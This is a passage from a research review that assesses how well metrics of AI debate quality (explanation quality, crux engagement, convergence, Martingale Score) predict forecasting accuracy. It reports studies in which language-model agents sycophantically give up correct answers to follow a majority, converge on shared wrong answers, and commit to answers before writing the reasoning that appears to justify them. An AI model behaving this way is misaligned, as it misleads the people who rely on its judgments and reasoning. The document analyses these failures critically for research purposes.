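The older features include word categories, measures of complexity and a program that detects comparisons with similar past cases. These features and word count are fairly good at identifying skilled forecasters but nearly useless for single forecasts. The reasoning patterns work better for both. For single forecasts, one explanation is slightly more informative than the forecaster's record over the previous season.

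GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so leakage could have affected its scores for questions from 2011 to 2015. To check this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights, without refitting them, to a separate study whose questions resolved in summer 2025. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so leakage can't explain most of the result. However, this check is weaker evidence than its 42,809 explanations might suggest, because they cover only 24 questions.

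The composite also predicted accuracy better than human readers did in the original tournament. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness, and their average ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the composite. The raters strongly preferred long explanations. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of word count, which was almost unrelated to accuracy. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which counted most against a forecast in the composite.

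The comparison isn't quite fair to the human raters, because they saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the forecast. In the composite for single forecasts, the pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the probability matches the explanation, which can't be judged without seeing both. Some of the composite's advantage may therefore come from GPT-4o having seen the forecast. The comparison included no benchmark based on the forecast itself, such as its distance from the crowd's forecast. In the 2025 study, raters judged how much an explanation helped them update their own forecasts, and their ratings did slightly better than the composite on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16).

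### Why the best predictor did little for the crowd's forecast

Karvetski and colleagues then asked whether the scores could improve a crowd's forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, ranked them by various indicators, and kept the top twenty or ten. They compared the mean and median of the selected forecasts with those of all thirty.

The single-forecast composite best predicted which forecasts would be accurate, but selecting forecasts by it did little to improve the crowd's forecast, especially when forecasts were combined by taking the median. Ranking forecasters gave the clearest gains, either by past accuracy or by the composite averaged over all of a person's explanations that season.

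The composite can identify bad forecasts, but it can't distinguish good ones from average ones. Among nine equal groups of forecasts sorted by composite score, the lowest did worse than the local crowd by 0.13 on the Brier score, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed across the top six groups.

Removing bad forecasts usually improves a median only slightly, because they already have little effect on it. Suppose five people forecast an event at 0.05, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and it happens. The 0.05 came with a terrible explanation, so we drop it. The mean rises from 0.51 to 0.625, and its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.14. But the median rises only from 0.60 to 0.625, and its score improves from 0.16 to 0.14.

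The same could easily happen with debates. If researchers hold ten debates on a question and keep the five with the most crux engagement, the median forecast of those five may be no better than the median of all ten, even if engagement predicts accuracy. The metric would still be useful to someone who has only one debate and needs to know whether to ignore that debate. A validation study should therefore report a correlation and also test the metric in the way people will use it.

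### Whether better explanations cause better forecasts

The correlations don't show that better reasoning made the forecasts more accurate. The tournament offers some experimental evidence, because the organisers gave a random subset of forecasters training in probability. Among people new to a season, the 214 with training scored higher than the 199 without it on patterns such as statistical reasoning, after adjusting for length, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate. Explanations can therefore improve without a detectable improvement in forecasts, though a comparison of so few people could have missed a worthwhile effect on accuracy.

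*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts that ask language models for particular styles of reasoning. Asking models to think step by step and consider how often similar events happen improved the Brier score by an estimated 0.008. A superforecaster's prompt that asked for a calculation with conditional odds made the forecasts worse. So telling a model to reason in a recommended way helps only slightly at best.

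*WorldReasoner* (2026) comes closer to testing the content of models' reasoning. It compares correct and incorrect forecasts on how many of the key events the model identified and how good its sources were. But removing contaminated forecasts left few for each model, so the results for individual models are only exploratory.

### Making agents answer each other

In all of these studies, each piece of reasoning has a single author. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant study of an exchange, argues that AI agents in a typical debate don't really engage with each other. Each agent revises its answer after seeing everyone else's, so it may just follow the majority, and no agent is assigned to find the mistake in a particular answer.

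Their method, TrueMAD, adds a step before each revision in which every agent sends each of the others a separate message about the recipient's reasoning. A message may support an argument, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Recipients can ignore the advice when they revise their answers. With four agents, the step adds 12 messages per revision. The agents answer independently in the first round, then revise four times.

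Bao and colleagues tested TrueMAD on 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and 200 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. All of these have known answers, but none are forecasting questions. The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from 2025.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also rated the agents' replies from 1 to 10 on three qualities. Rebuttal precision, the closest of the three to crux engagement, measures whether a reply addresses a specific argument, finds the exact error, and explains why it is wrong and what follows from it. Evidence independence measures whether an agent keeps or changes its position because of reasons rather than because others agree. Novel contribution measures whether the reply adds something relevant, such as a counterexample or a missing condition.

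The table shows the final accuracy of individual agents, with the average rating for rebuttal precision in brackets.

| Type of debate | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.8% (3.16) | 54.1% (3.86) | 77.9% (3.84) |
| Ordinary, with an instruction to evaluate the others' answers | 30.4% (3.41) | 55.3% (4.53) | 78.0% (4.99) |
| Agents use different reasoning strategies | 30.3% (2.88) | 56.1% (4.23) | 77.8% (5.13) |
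| TrueMAD | 35.4% (3.82) | 58.0% (4.86) | 79.3% (5.42) |
| TrueMAD, with different strategies | 34.6% (3.51) | 62.3% (4.68) | 81.5% (5.24) |

TrueMAD improved on ordinary debate by 3.6 percentage points on average. It helped most on questions where at least half of the agents started with a wrong answer, raising accuracy by about 7 points. On AIME, ordinary debate was more likely to make an agent abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. With TrueMAD, a correction was about twice as likely as a new error.

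Because TrueMAD uses many more messages, Bao and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of extra messages. In one, the agents received general notes not about any particular agent's answer. In the other, each agent criticised its own answer three times. TrueMAD was more accurate than both on every task, by averages of 2.6 and 3.2 points. This is decent evidence that directing criticism at a specific agent's reasoning helps. But the versions started from separately generated answers, and some of the gaps are small. On AIME, self-criticism reached 33.3%, and TrueMAD's results had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across its three runs.

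The ratings are a less reliable guide to accuracy than these results suggest. On TruthfulQA, telling agents to evaluate each other's answers raised rebuttal precision from 3.84 to 4.99 but accuracy by only 0.1 points. Giving them different strategies raised the rating further, to 5.13, while accuracy fell slightly. Combining TrueMAD with different strategies gave lower ratings than TrueMAD alone on all three tasks, but higher accuracy on two of them. A rough calculation from the table gives correlations between the rating and accuracy of 0.82 on AIME, 0.67 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.46 on TruthfulQA. With only five types of debate, even the highest correlation has a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.99. The correlations are also across types of debate, not individual debates.

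The rating may also depend on knowing the answer. The instructions tell DeepSeek to rate the reasoning, not whether it agrees with the answer, but a judge can hardly tell whether a reply "locates the exact error" in a mathematical argument without knowing what the error is. A judge that can solve the problem will rate correct rebuttals higher, which creates a correlation with accuracy. That correlation wouldn't carry over to a question about the next election, because the judge can't know the answer.

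*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) has the same difficulty with its logic puzzles about who is lying. Another model rated the soundness of each argument. In most cases, agents that followed the sound arguments ended up correct more than 90% of the time, and agents that didn't were correct less than 55% of the time. But anyone who can recognise a sound argument in a logic puzzle has nearly solved it. Wu and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of final accuracy was the agents' accuracy before the debate, which is another reason to adjust for it.

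### The case for and against crux engagement

These studies give some reason to expect that crux engagement will predict accuracy. The tournament shows that written reasoning helps predict whether a forecast is good, beyond what its length and the author's reputation predict. TrueMAD shows that agents can do better when they respond to particular arguments than when they use the same number of messages for something else. Crux engagement should also be more relevant to accuracy than rebuttal precision, because it gives more weight to the points that would change the forecast. A debater who precisely refutes a trivial claim about a candidate's birthplace would score high on rebuttal precision but get no credit for crux engagement.

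But if the effect exists, it is probably small. Although the composite combines many patterns, with weights chosen to predict accuracy, its correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts in a new season was only 0.16. By the earlier formula, detecting a correlation of this size takes about 300 independent questions. Of the 50 individual patterns the researchers kept, 37 had correlations no larger than about 0.03. If a crux-engagement score also had a correlation of 0.03, detecting it would take about 8,700 questions.

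Two of the patterns most like crux engagement got zero weight in the composites for single forecasts and for forecasters. One was whether the forecaster says what would lead them to change the forecast, which is close to naming a crux. The other was whether they acknowledge considerations that point the other way. Both could still be useful, since LASSO can drop a good predictor that overlaps with others. A third pattern, disagreeing with a teammate's point, is the closest to actual engagement, but it was so rare that the researchers left it out. So we learn almost nothing from the tournament about what happens when forecasters argue with each other.

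The two kinds of measure also differ in a more basic way, because the quality of an explanation depends only on its author, while engagement depends on both debaters. Suppose debater A makes a careful case that high prices will cost the president's party the election, and debater B talks about something else. A's explanation is good, but the debate has little engagement. Now suppose two badly informed debaters answer each other on every crux, and B rebuts the point about prices with a false claim about wages. Engagement is perfect, but the judge may forecast worse than before. If the debate were about a mathematics problem, someone could check the rebuttal and find the mistake, but the judge of a forecast may have no way to detect it.

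The annotator could cause problems besides rewarding fluency. Karvetski and colleagues also found that their scores depended heavily on how they asked for them. When GPT-4o scored one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only 60% of its scores stayed the same. For the pattern in which the forecast doesn't match the explanation, it gave the top score to 497 of 500 explanations. A researcher who asks a model only whether a debater answered a crux may get a yes nearly every time. Having the model choose between several labels, such as "gives a reason", "only disagrees" and "changes the subject", and checking that it uses all of them would be safer.

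A reasonable guess is that crux engagement correlates positively with accuracy gain in single debates, but at less than 0.16, and that most of the correlation comes from debates with hardly any engagement doing worse than the rest. Nobody has the evidence to be confident about this.

### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would separate engagement from the quality of each side's writing. For each unresolved forecasting question, the researchers could have debaters with different cruxes write opening statements for each side. Each debater then replies to several opponents. The researchers can now put together two versions of a debate between A and B:

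- In the matched version, the judge reads the two openings and the replies that A and B wrote to each other.
- In the mismatched version, the judge reads the same openings, but the replies are ones that A and B wrote to other opponents on the same question.

Both versions have the same debaters, sides and length limits, and the replies should be about equally well written, but only the matched replies respond to the arguments that the judge has just read. The researchers give each version to a separate copy of the judge, check that the matched version has a higher engagement score, and compare the forecasts once the question resolves. If the matched version leads to better forecasts, engagement is valuable in itself. If the two do equally well, any correlation between engagement and accuracy in ordinary debates probably arises because better debaters both engage more and write better arguments.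 The mismatched replies might confuse the judge, so a third copy should read only the openings to show whether the matched replies helped or the mismatched ones did harm.

By the earlier estimate, detecting a difference of 0.01 in log loss would take around 1,000 questions. The researchers could also use the same debates to test the score itself. Among the matched versions, they would check whether engagement predicts the judge's final accuracy after adjusting for the judge's starting forecast, the length of the debate and the explanation quality of the two openings. If it doesn't, they could score only the openings and skip identifying cruxes.

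Researchers could test whether the annotator rewards fluency by editing a sample of replies. They would rewrite the real answers in clumsy language, keeping the reasons, and polish the replies that answer nothing. A good annotator would give each reply the same score as before.

Finally, the researchers should take the median forecast from several matched debates on each question and test whether dropping the debates with the least crux engagement makes it more accurate.

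## Testing convergence against outcomes

Debaters who answer each other's arguments often end up closer together, but this does not necessarily make the group's forecast more accurate. Suppose three AI systems forecast an event at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and after a discussion they revise their forecasts to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The variance of their forecasts has fallen from 0.06 to 0.0017, or by about 97%. But the group's mean forecast is still 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, the same as before the discussion.

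The individual forecasts did improve on average, which could easily mislead a researcher. If the event happens, the average of the three Brier scores falls from 0.31 to 0.25. The improvement follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

average squared error of the forecasts = squared error of their mean + their variance

When forecasts converge but their mean stays the same, their variance shrinks and their average score has to improve by the same amount, even if nobody has learned anything. So a study that averages the debaters' individual scores will tend to find that convergence predicts accuracy because of arithmetic. The researchers should instead score the mean of the debaters' forecasts or the forecast of a separate judge.

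### When agreement should track the truth

Agreement is a good sign when the sides had different evidence and each learned what the other knew. Suppose two forecasters begin at even odds. One finds evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, and moves to 0.8. The other finds unrelated evidence that is two-thirds as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, and moves to 0.4. If they share what they found, they can multiply the two ratios to get odds of 8 to 3, a probability of about 0.73. They now agree on a number closer to the forecast with the stronger evidence, rather than on the average of 0.6.

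If their evidence had favored the same answer and moved them to 0.8 and 0.7, pooling it would have moved both to about 0.90, higher than either forecast. A pair that settles on the average, 0.75, converges just as completely but ignores much of what the two know.

People can also agree without sharing their evidence. Chang and Chang cite a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann and later work on repeated exchanges. Together, these results show that people who start from the same prior beliefs and keep honestly telling each other their probabilities will eventually agree, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private, and the question is whether the coins match. Each says 0.5, whatever they saw, so they agree at once and learn nothing by repeating their forecasts. If they told each other how their coins landed, they would both know the answer.

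Agreement is an even weaker sign of accuracy when one side copies the other or gives in to a majority, or when both make the same mistake because they learned from the same data. These cases produce the same convergence score as a real exchange of evidence.

### How AI systems come to agree

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured the extent to which agreement among AI systems depends on argument. Seven AI judges from different companies decided whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct, first alone and then over three rounds in which they saw the other judges' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. Shu ran the code to check the verdicts. One round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When judges changed their verdicts, they moved to the majority's side 96.3% of the time.

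Shu then repeated the first round with parts of the discussion missing. Having judges review the code a second time, without input from the others, produced 79.6% of the original increase in unanimity. Showing them the others' verdicts without the reasoning produced 91.5%, and showing them random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69%. Adding the real reasoning to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1).

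However, Shu could follow only 291 of the 600 pieces of code through every round. A piece dropped out whenever a judge gave an unreadable answer, which happened far more often on disputed pieces. On the pieces that survived the first round of discussion, the judges had already been right 92% of the time before it began, so discussion had little room to help.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) also compared debate with reconsidering alone, and found that the other agents mattered much more. Three copies of a small model answered each question, then either debated it or reconsidered it separately for the same number of rounds. Among groups that initially disagreed, 94% to 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear how much agreement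 reconsidering alone usually produces. Any study of convergence should therefore include it as a control.

The agents often settled on a new answer before giving any reasons for it. When an agent changed its answer after reading the others' responses, Batra and colleagues went back to the point before it had written any reasoning and made it answer immediately. It already gave the new answer in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% for agents that had reconsidered alone. An annotator reading the transcript would see the agent weigh the other side's case and then change its answer, but the agent may have settled on that answer before writing the reasoning.

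The agents still responded to arguments. One model's answer shifted more than twice as far when it saw only the other agents' reasoning as when it saw only their answers. The agents also gave more weight to a peer with a good track record than to one introduced as a professor. Deferring to someone with a good record is often sensible, but the agreement of an agent that defers adds little independent support.

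### Whether agents that agree are right

In Batra and colleagues' study, on questions with known answers, debate made the majority vote only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote, and the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. But compared with having each agent reconsider alone, debate increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. Of the groups that started split two to one and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% adopted the original majority's answer.

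Three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters under the formula for effective panel size, which implies that their errors had a correlation of at least 0.9. Agents that reconsidered alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters. The models had 8 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and larger models may be more likely to keep their original answers under debate.

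Agreement can still be informative when unanimous errors increase, because anything that makes agents agree more will usually produce more right agreements as well as more wrong ones. The relevant measure is how often agents are right when they agree. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They told teams of three models how the members related to each other, such as how much they trusted one another or how they responded to each other's opinions and proposals. They kept the models, questions and debate rules the same.

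The table shows one team's results when this response was either fully negative or fully positive. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Counts are per 100 questions on which the models initially disagreed.

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree on the right answer | 23 | 45 |
| All three agree on a wrong answer | 11 | 32 |
| Still divided | 66 | 23 |
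| Share of agreements that are right | 66.9% | 58.4% |

The positive instructions produced 43 more agreements per 100 questions, and nearly half of the extra ones were wrong. This comparison is approximate because the instructions also affected the models' first answers, so the disputed questions were not exactly the same in the two conditions.

More agreement did not reliably mean lower accuracy. In this team, positive instructions produced more accurate majority votes than negative ones. But across two teams, two sets of questions and three kinds of relationship, positive instructions lowered accuracy relative to no instructions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even telling the models that their relations were neutral reduced both agreement and accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

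Shen and colleagues gave the same instructions for OpinionQA, a set of opinion questions with no correct answers. In both teams, and for all three kinds of relationship, the models agreed more often under positive instructions than under negative ones. The MMLU-Pro answer key shows that many of the extra agreements on that test were wrong. Without a key for OpinionQA, the convergence scores alone can't show whether the models reasoned better or were just more accommodating.

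*Belief Engine* (2026) shows that agents' openness to persuasion can by itself change how much they converge. It measures the distance between two agents' stances on contested topics. In debates about compulsory voting, this distance shrank by 1.305 between two agents that the researchers had made open to persuasion, and by 0.357 between two that resisted it. So a researcher comparing convergence across models may be measuring how readily each model revises its stance.

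### Sycophancy

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, as a cause of these failures. They ran debates between two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B or a mix of the two. Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. It is the share of these that did not end with every agent giving the right answer.

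For two Llama agents answering commonsense questions, the rate was 86%. For two Qwens and a Llama on MMLU-Pro, it was 27%. This team reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the better of the two models alone, so some debates did help. The measure's name is also misleading, because "collapse" includes cases where agents keep disagreeing as well as cases where they agree on a wrong answer.

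Another model rated how much each debater echoed the others. Across the commonsense debates, this rating correlated at 0.90 with how often agents gave up a correct answer during a disagreement. The second measure counts only harmful changes of mind, so the correlation is weaker evidence against agreeable debaters than its size suggests. An agent that readily adopts other agents' answers will abandon more correct answers but also pick up more correct ones, and the correlation doesn't show which effect is larger.

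Yao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. They instructed each agent to act at one of eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that valued independence to a "peacemaker" that valued harmony. In two-agent commonsense debates, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% for two Qwens and from 79.0% to 82.1% for a Qwen and a Llama. The worst combinations generally had very agreeable debaters, while the best were less agreeable overall but often mixed the two styles. The differences are small, and comparing the best and worst of dozens of combinations exaggerates them, since some will do well or badly by luck.

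Other studies show that agreed answers are more accurate in some subjects than in others, and that debate can reduce agreement. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tested a rule that ends a debate as soon as the agents agree. When the rule stopped debates early, the agreed answer was right 94.9% of the time in the best subject and 67.9% in the worst. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), ordinary debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one question set and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another.

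All of these results come from tasks with known answers. Agents can often check a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, which gives correct answers an advantage in the discussion. They can't check a forecast about the next election in the same way, so agreement on forecasts is probably a weaker sign of accuracy. The closest evidence from real forecasts is the deliberation study described earlier, in which groups of identical models did not forecast better after deliberating.

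### When discussion helps people

People also copy and defer to one another, but hearing arguments can make them much more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people with no relevant expertise chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI system that argued for one answer did not help.

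Other participants read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion added no measurable benefit, and accuracy afterwards was 62.2%. A simple majority vote among people who had read the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time.

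The same study ran panels of AI judges, some of which were told to hold a false belief about the topic. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When seven judges based on several models discussed the question without having to agree, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The direction of the switches explains much of this difference. In panels of seven identical models, minority judges with the true belief gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief did so 8.6% of the time. In the diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. We can't be sure that the mixture of models was responsible, because the judges in the diverse panels also had different personas.

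The study cites earlier research on crowds with mixed findings. Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds, but Navajas and colleagues reported in 2018 that the combined conclusions of a few small debates beat the wisdom of a large crowd.

These findings are compatible, since a crowd's errors cancel out only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose 100 people talk in 20 separate groups of five, and each group ends in complete agreement. If the groups' errors are independent, there are still 20 independent estimates to average. If all 100 talk together and their errors end up with a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as accurate as the average of three independent people's estimates. This is a reason to hold several separate AI debates on a question and combine their results, rather than put every agent into one long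 discussion.

### What a convergence metric has to separate

In the election debate, A starts at 0.65 and B at 0.40, and they could reach near-perfect agreement in several ways. Suppose the evidence raised in the debate supports a 0.62 probability of a Democratic win, and that this is also the true chance.

| How the debate ends | A and B finish at | Fall in the gap | Mean | Expected Brier score of the mean |
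|---|---|---|---|---|
| They split the difference | 0.53 and 0.52 | 96% | 0.525 | 0.245 |
| B accepts A's better evidence | 0.62 and 0.61 | 96% | 0.615 | 0.236 |
| A gives in to B | 0.42 and 0.41 | 96% | 0.415 | 0.278 |

The mean was 0.525 before the debate, with an expected score of 0.245. The three endings have the same convergence score, but one improves the forecast, one makes it worse, and one, where the sides meet at the midpoint, leaves it unchanged. A useful metric therefore must account for which direction the sides moved. It must also distinguish movement that followed new evidence from movement that followed a repeated assertion, or that would have happened if each side had simply thought again.

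Chang and Chang's warranted convergence ratio, the share of movement that coincides with new evidence, deals with only part of this problem because it counts all movement on a turn with new evidence as justified, whatever the direction.

The ratio also measures movement in a single belief for the whole group. If researchers use the group's mean as that belief, the ratio is undefined in the example with three forecasters, because the mean never moves and the calculation gives zero divided by zero. Calculating the ratio separately for each debater would avoid this.

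A more serious problem is that judges can move at the same time as new evidence appears without moving because of it. In Shu's study, 93% of the increase in unanimity came in the first round of discussion, when the judges first saw each other's reasoning. The ratio would probably count most of that movement as justified, yet the judges converged almost as much when they saw only each other's verdicts.

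Chang and Chang leave evaluating the ratio to future work, and nobody else appears to have tested it against outcomes. The definition is plausible, but a high score is not yet evidence that a forecast is accurate.

Two of their other proposals would fill some of the gaps. One is to track the distance between the agents throughout the debate. They expect agents in a healthy debate to stay apart or move further apart while exploring possibilities, then come together as evidence arrives. Agents that converge from the first turn without considering anything new have probably agreed too soon. Most of the AI discussions in Shu's study would look unhealthy by this standard.

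The other is to give the evidence from the debate, without the arguments or the final positions, to a judge that took no part in it, and use the judge's forecast to estimate which side had the better support. If that forecast is 0.62, B's move from 0.40 to 0.61 is towards the evidence and A's move from 0.65 to 0.42 is away from it. The judge should come from a different family of models, since one that tends to make the same mistakes as the debaters would also make them when judging the evidence. If the judge forecasts more accurately than the debaters, it may be simpler to use its forecasts and ignore convergence.

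### Testing it on forecasts

The researchers could run each forecasting question under three conditions to find out how much of the movement depends on argument. The debaters would reconsider their forecasts alone in the first, see only each other's probabilities in the second, and have a full debate in the third. Suppose the gap between A's and B's forecasts shrinks by 0.05 when they reconsider alone, by 0.10 when they see the probabilities, and by 0.14 when they debate. Only the last 0.04 depends on the arguments, but researchers using an ordinary convergence score would credit the debate with all 0.14.

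Once the questions resolve, the researchers can check whether this extra movement predicts a better forecast from the judge and whether the full 0.14 predicts it equally well. They should average several runs of each condition, because a difference between two single runs would be very noisy.

They should also compare convergence with the agreement that existed before the debate, which takes little effort to measure. In Shu's study, the judges' majority verdict was right 65.3% of the time when they had initially split four to three, and 85.5% of the time otherwise. After three rounds of discussion, every remaining wrong verdict was unanimous. A narrow initial split was therefore a sign that the verdict was less reliable, and discussion removed that sign, which is another reason to collect private forecasts before the debate.

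## Testing measures of belief change and consistency against outcomes

A convergence score compares two debaters' beliefs, but two other kinds of metric need only one reasoner's stated probabilities. The Martingale Score measures how well a reasoner's starting belief predicts later changes in that belief, and consistency checks measure whether its probabilities for related events contradict each other. Researchers have compared both with the accuracy of resolved forecasts, then recommended them for questions whose answers are far off or will never come. This work therefore comes closest to testing the whole proposal.

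### Why nobody should be able to predict a rational reasoner's updates

In the election debate, A starts at 0.65 and sees a 75% chance that the polls on high prices will raise its forecast to 0.70, and a 25% chance that they will lower it to 0.50. The expected change is 0.75 × 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 0. If A expected the polls to raise its forecast on average, it would have a reason to raise the forecast before seeing them. Statisticians call a quantity whose expected change is always zero a martingale.

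It follows that someone who knows only A's starting forecasts shouldn't be able to predict which way A will move. To test this, *Martingale Score* collects a reasoner's beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions and fits a straight line:

update = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

The score is the estimated slope, β₁. A positive slope means that the reasoner tends to move further towards whatever it already believed, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Here is a small example:

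| Question | Before | After | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |

The average prior is 0.5 and the average update is zero. To get the slope, we multiply each prior's distance from 0.5 by its update, add the products (0.024), and divide by the sum of the squared distances (0.20). The slope is 0.12, so a prior that is 0.1 higher goes with an update that is 0.012 higher. If the four updates had been +0.10, −0.10, −0.10 and +0.10, the slope would have been zero, even though the reasoner would have changed its mind much more.

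A rational reasoner expects its own updates to average zero, but they will do so only if its starting beliefs were well calibrated. Suppose an underconfident model gives a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time. If good reasoning moves these forecasts to 0.65 and 0.35, they become more accurate, but the slope is 0.5, which looks like extreme entrenchment. An overconfident model whose reasoning improves its forecasts by moving them towards 0.5 would get a negative slope.

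### What the study found

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The first kind was forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The second kind came from r/ChangeMyView, the forum that supplied Reza's debate topics. For the third, the model had to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It had no special instructions, instructions to question its own opinion, or instructions to argue only for what it already believed. These combinations make 108 set-ups.

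GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave a probability for each step of the reasoning, and the score is calculated from these probabilities. Its instructions were to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score measures how a reader's belief changes, which may differ from how the reasoner's does. Two people each did the same task on about 20 problems and agreed well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

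The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought set-ups. All three exceptions were paper reviews in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief, which is where we would expect the most entrenchment. The table shows averages over the 18 set-ups of each type.

| Questions | Chain of thought: average score | Significant | Debate: average score | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
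| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 17 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

(The paper gives 0.086 for chain of thought on paper review, which matches the average of the published scores with their minus signs removed.)

With chain of thought, every model had a higher score on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting under the same instructions. The researchers suggest that entrenchment may be a more serious problem where nobody can check the answers. The higher scores could also have arisen because the models started out more cautious on the r/ChangeMyView questions, or because the judge measured their beliefs differently there.

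To validate the score, the researchers plotted each set-up's Brier score against the absolute value of its slope. On forecasting questions with chain of thought, set-ups with a slope near zero did slightly better than always answering 0.5, and those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse. The association remained when they adjusted in turn for question type, reasoning method, model and instructions.

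### How far the validation goes

Each point in this comparison is a whole set-up with more than 100 questions, so the correlation is at the system level. It has to be, because the Martingale Score is a slope, and estimating a slope takes many questions. A single debate about the inheritance tax therefore has no Martingale Score, and we can't use the metric to decide which of two such debates to trust.

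The evidence for causality is only partial, although the paper says at one point that it demonstrated causality. The researchers controlled the instructions, and telling a model to argue for its existing belief increased entrenchment on forecasting questions and stopped the reasoning from bringing forecasts any closer to the truth. So one-sided reasoning seems to be bad for forecasts. But the instruction could have affected the slope and the accuracy separately, so lowering the slope in some other way might not improve accuracy.

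The evidence for debate is much weaker. None of the 18 debate scores on forecasting questions differs significantly from zero, and 12 of them are negative. This doesn't show that debaters updated rationally, because the estimates are imprecise. One score of −0.093 wasn't significant, so its standard error must be at least 0.047, which is more than the average slope with chain of thought. When the true slope is close to zero, the absolute size of an estimate from a small sample is mostly noise, and a relationship between it and the Brier score wouldn't mean much.

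The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a link between the score and accuracy on paper review. They think this is because acceptance decisions are noisy, which is reasonable. However, of the two domains that can be scored, paper review is closer to a value question, because the "answer" is a judgement by other people. The score has therefore been linked to accuracy on forecasts, but not on the questions that most resemble its intended use.

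### How errors in the measured beliefs change the slope

Suppose the judge's estimate of the prior is too high by 0.05 on some question. The measured update (the final belief minus the measured prior) is then too low by 0.05. Errors like this tend to make high measured priors go with low measured updates, even if the reasoner is perfectly rational.

To see how large the effect is, call the true prior b, the true update d and the error in the measured prior e. The measured prior is b + e and the measured update is d − e. If the errors are unrelated to b and d, the covariance of these two quantities is cov(d, b) − var(e). Dividing by the variance of the measured prior, var(b) + var(e), gives:

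measured slope = r × true slope − (1 − r)

where r is the reliability of the measured prior, var(b) / (var(b) + var(e)). If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors have one of 0.05, r is 0.96. A rational reasoner would then get a slope of −0.038 instead of zero, and a reasoner with a true slope of 0.04 would get exactly zero.

Errors like this push the slope down, so they can't explain the study's positive scores, but they could explain why the debates on forecasting questions scored around zero. They also make comparisons unreliable, because a noisier measurement of the prior makes the reasoner look less entrenched.

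The judge, GPT-4o, filled in its beliefs for all the steps in one response, so it may have made the same error before and after an update. A shared error cancels out of the update and only shrinks the slope towards zero. But the judge also had the complete reasoning available when it filled in the first belief, although it was supposed to ignore the later steps. If it let 10% of the coming update into the prior, a rational reasoner would get a positive slope of about 0.014 when updates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 0.057 when the standard deviation is 0.2. Some of the measured entrenchment could therefore come from the judge's access to later steps.

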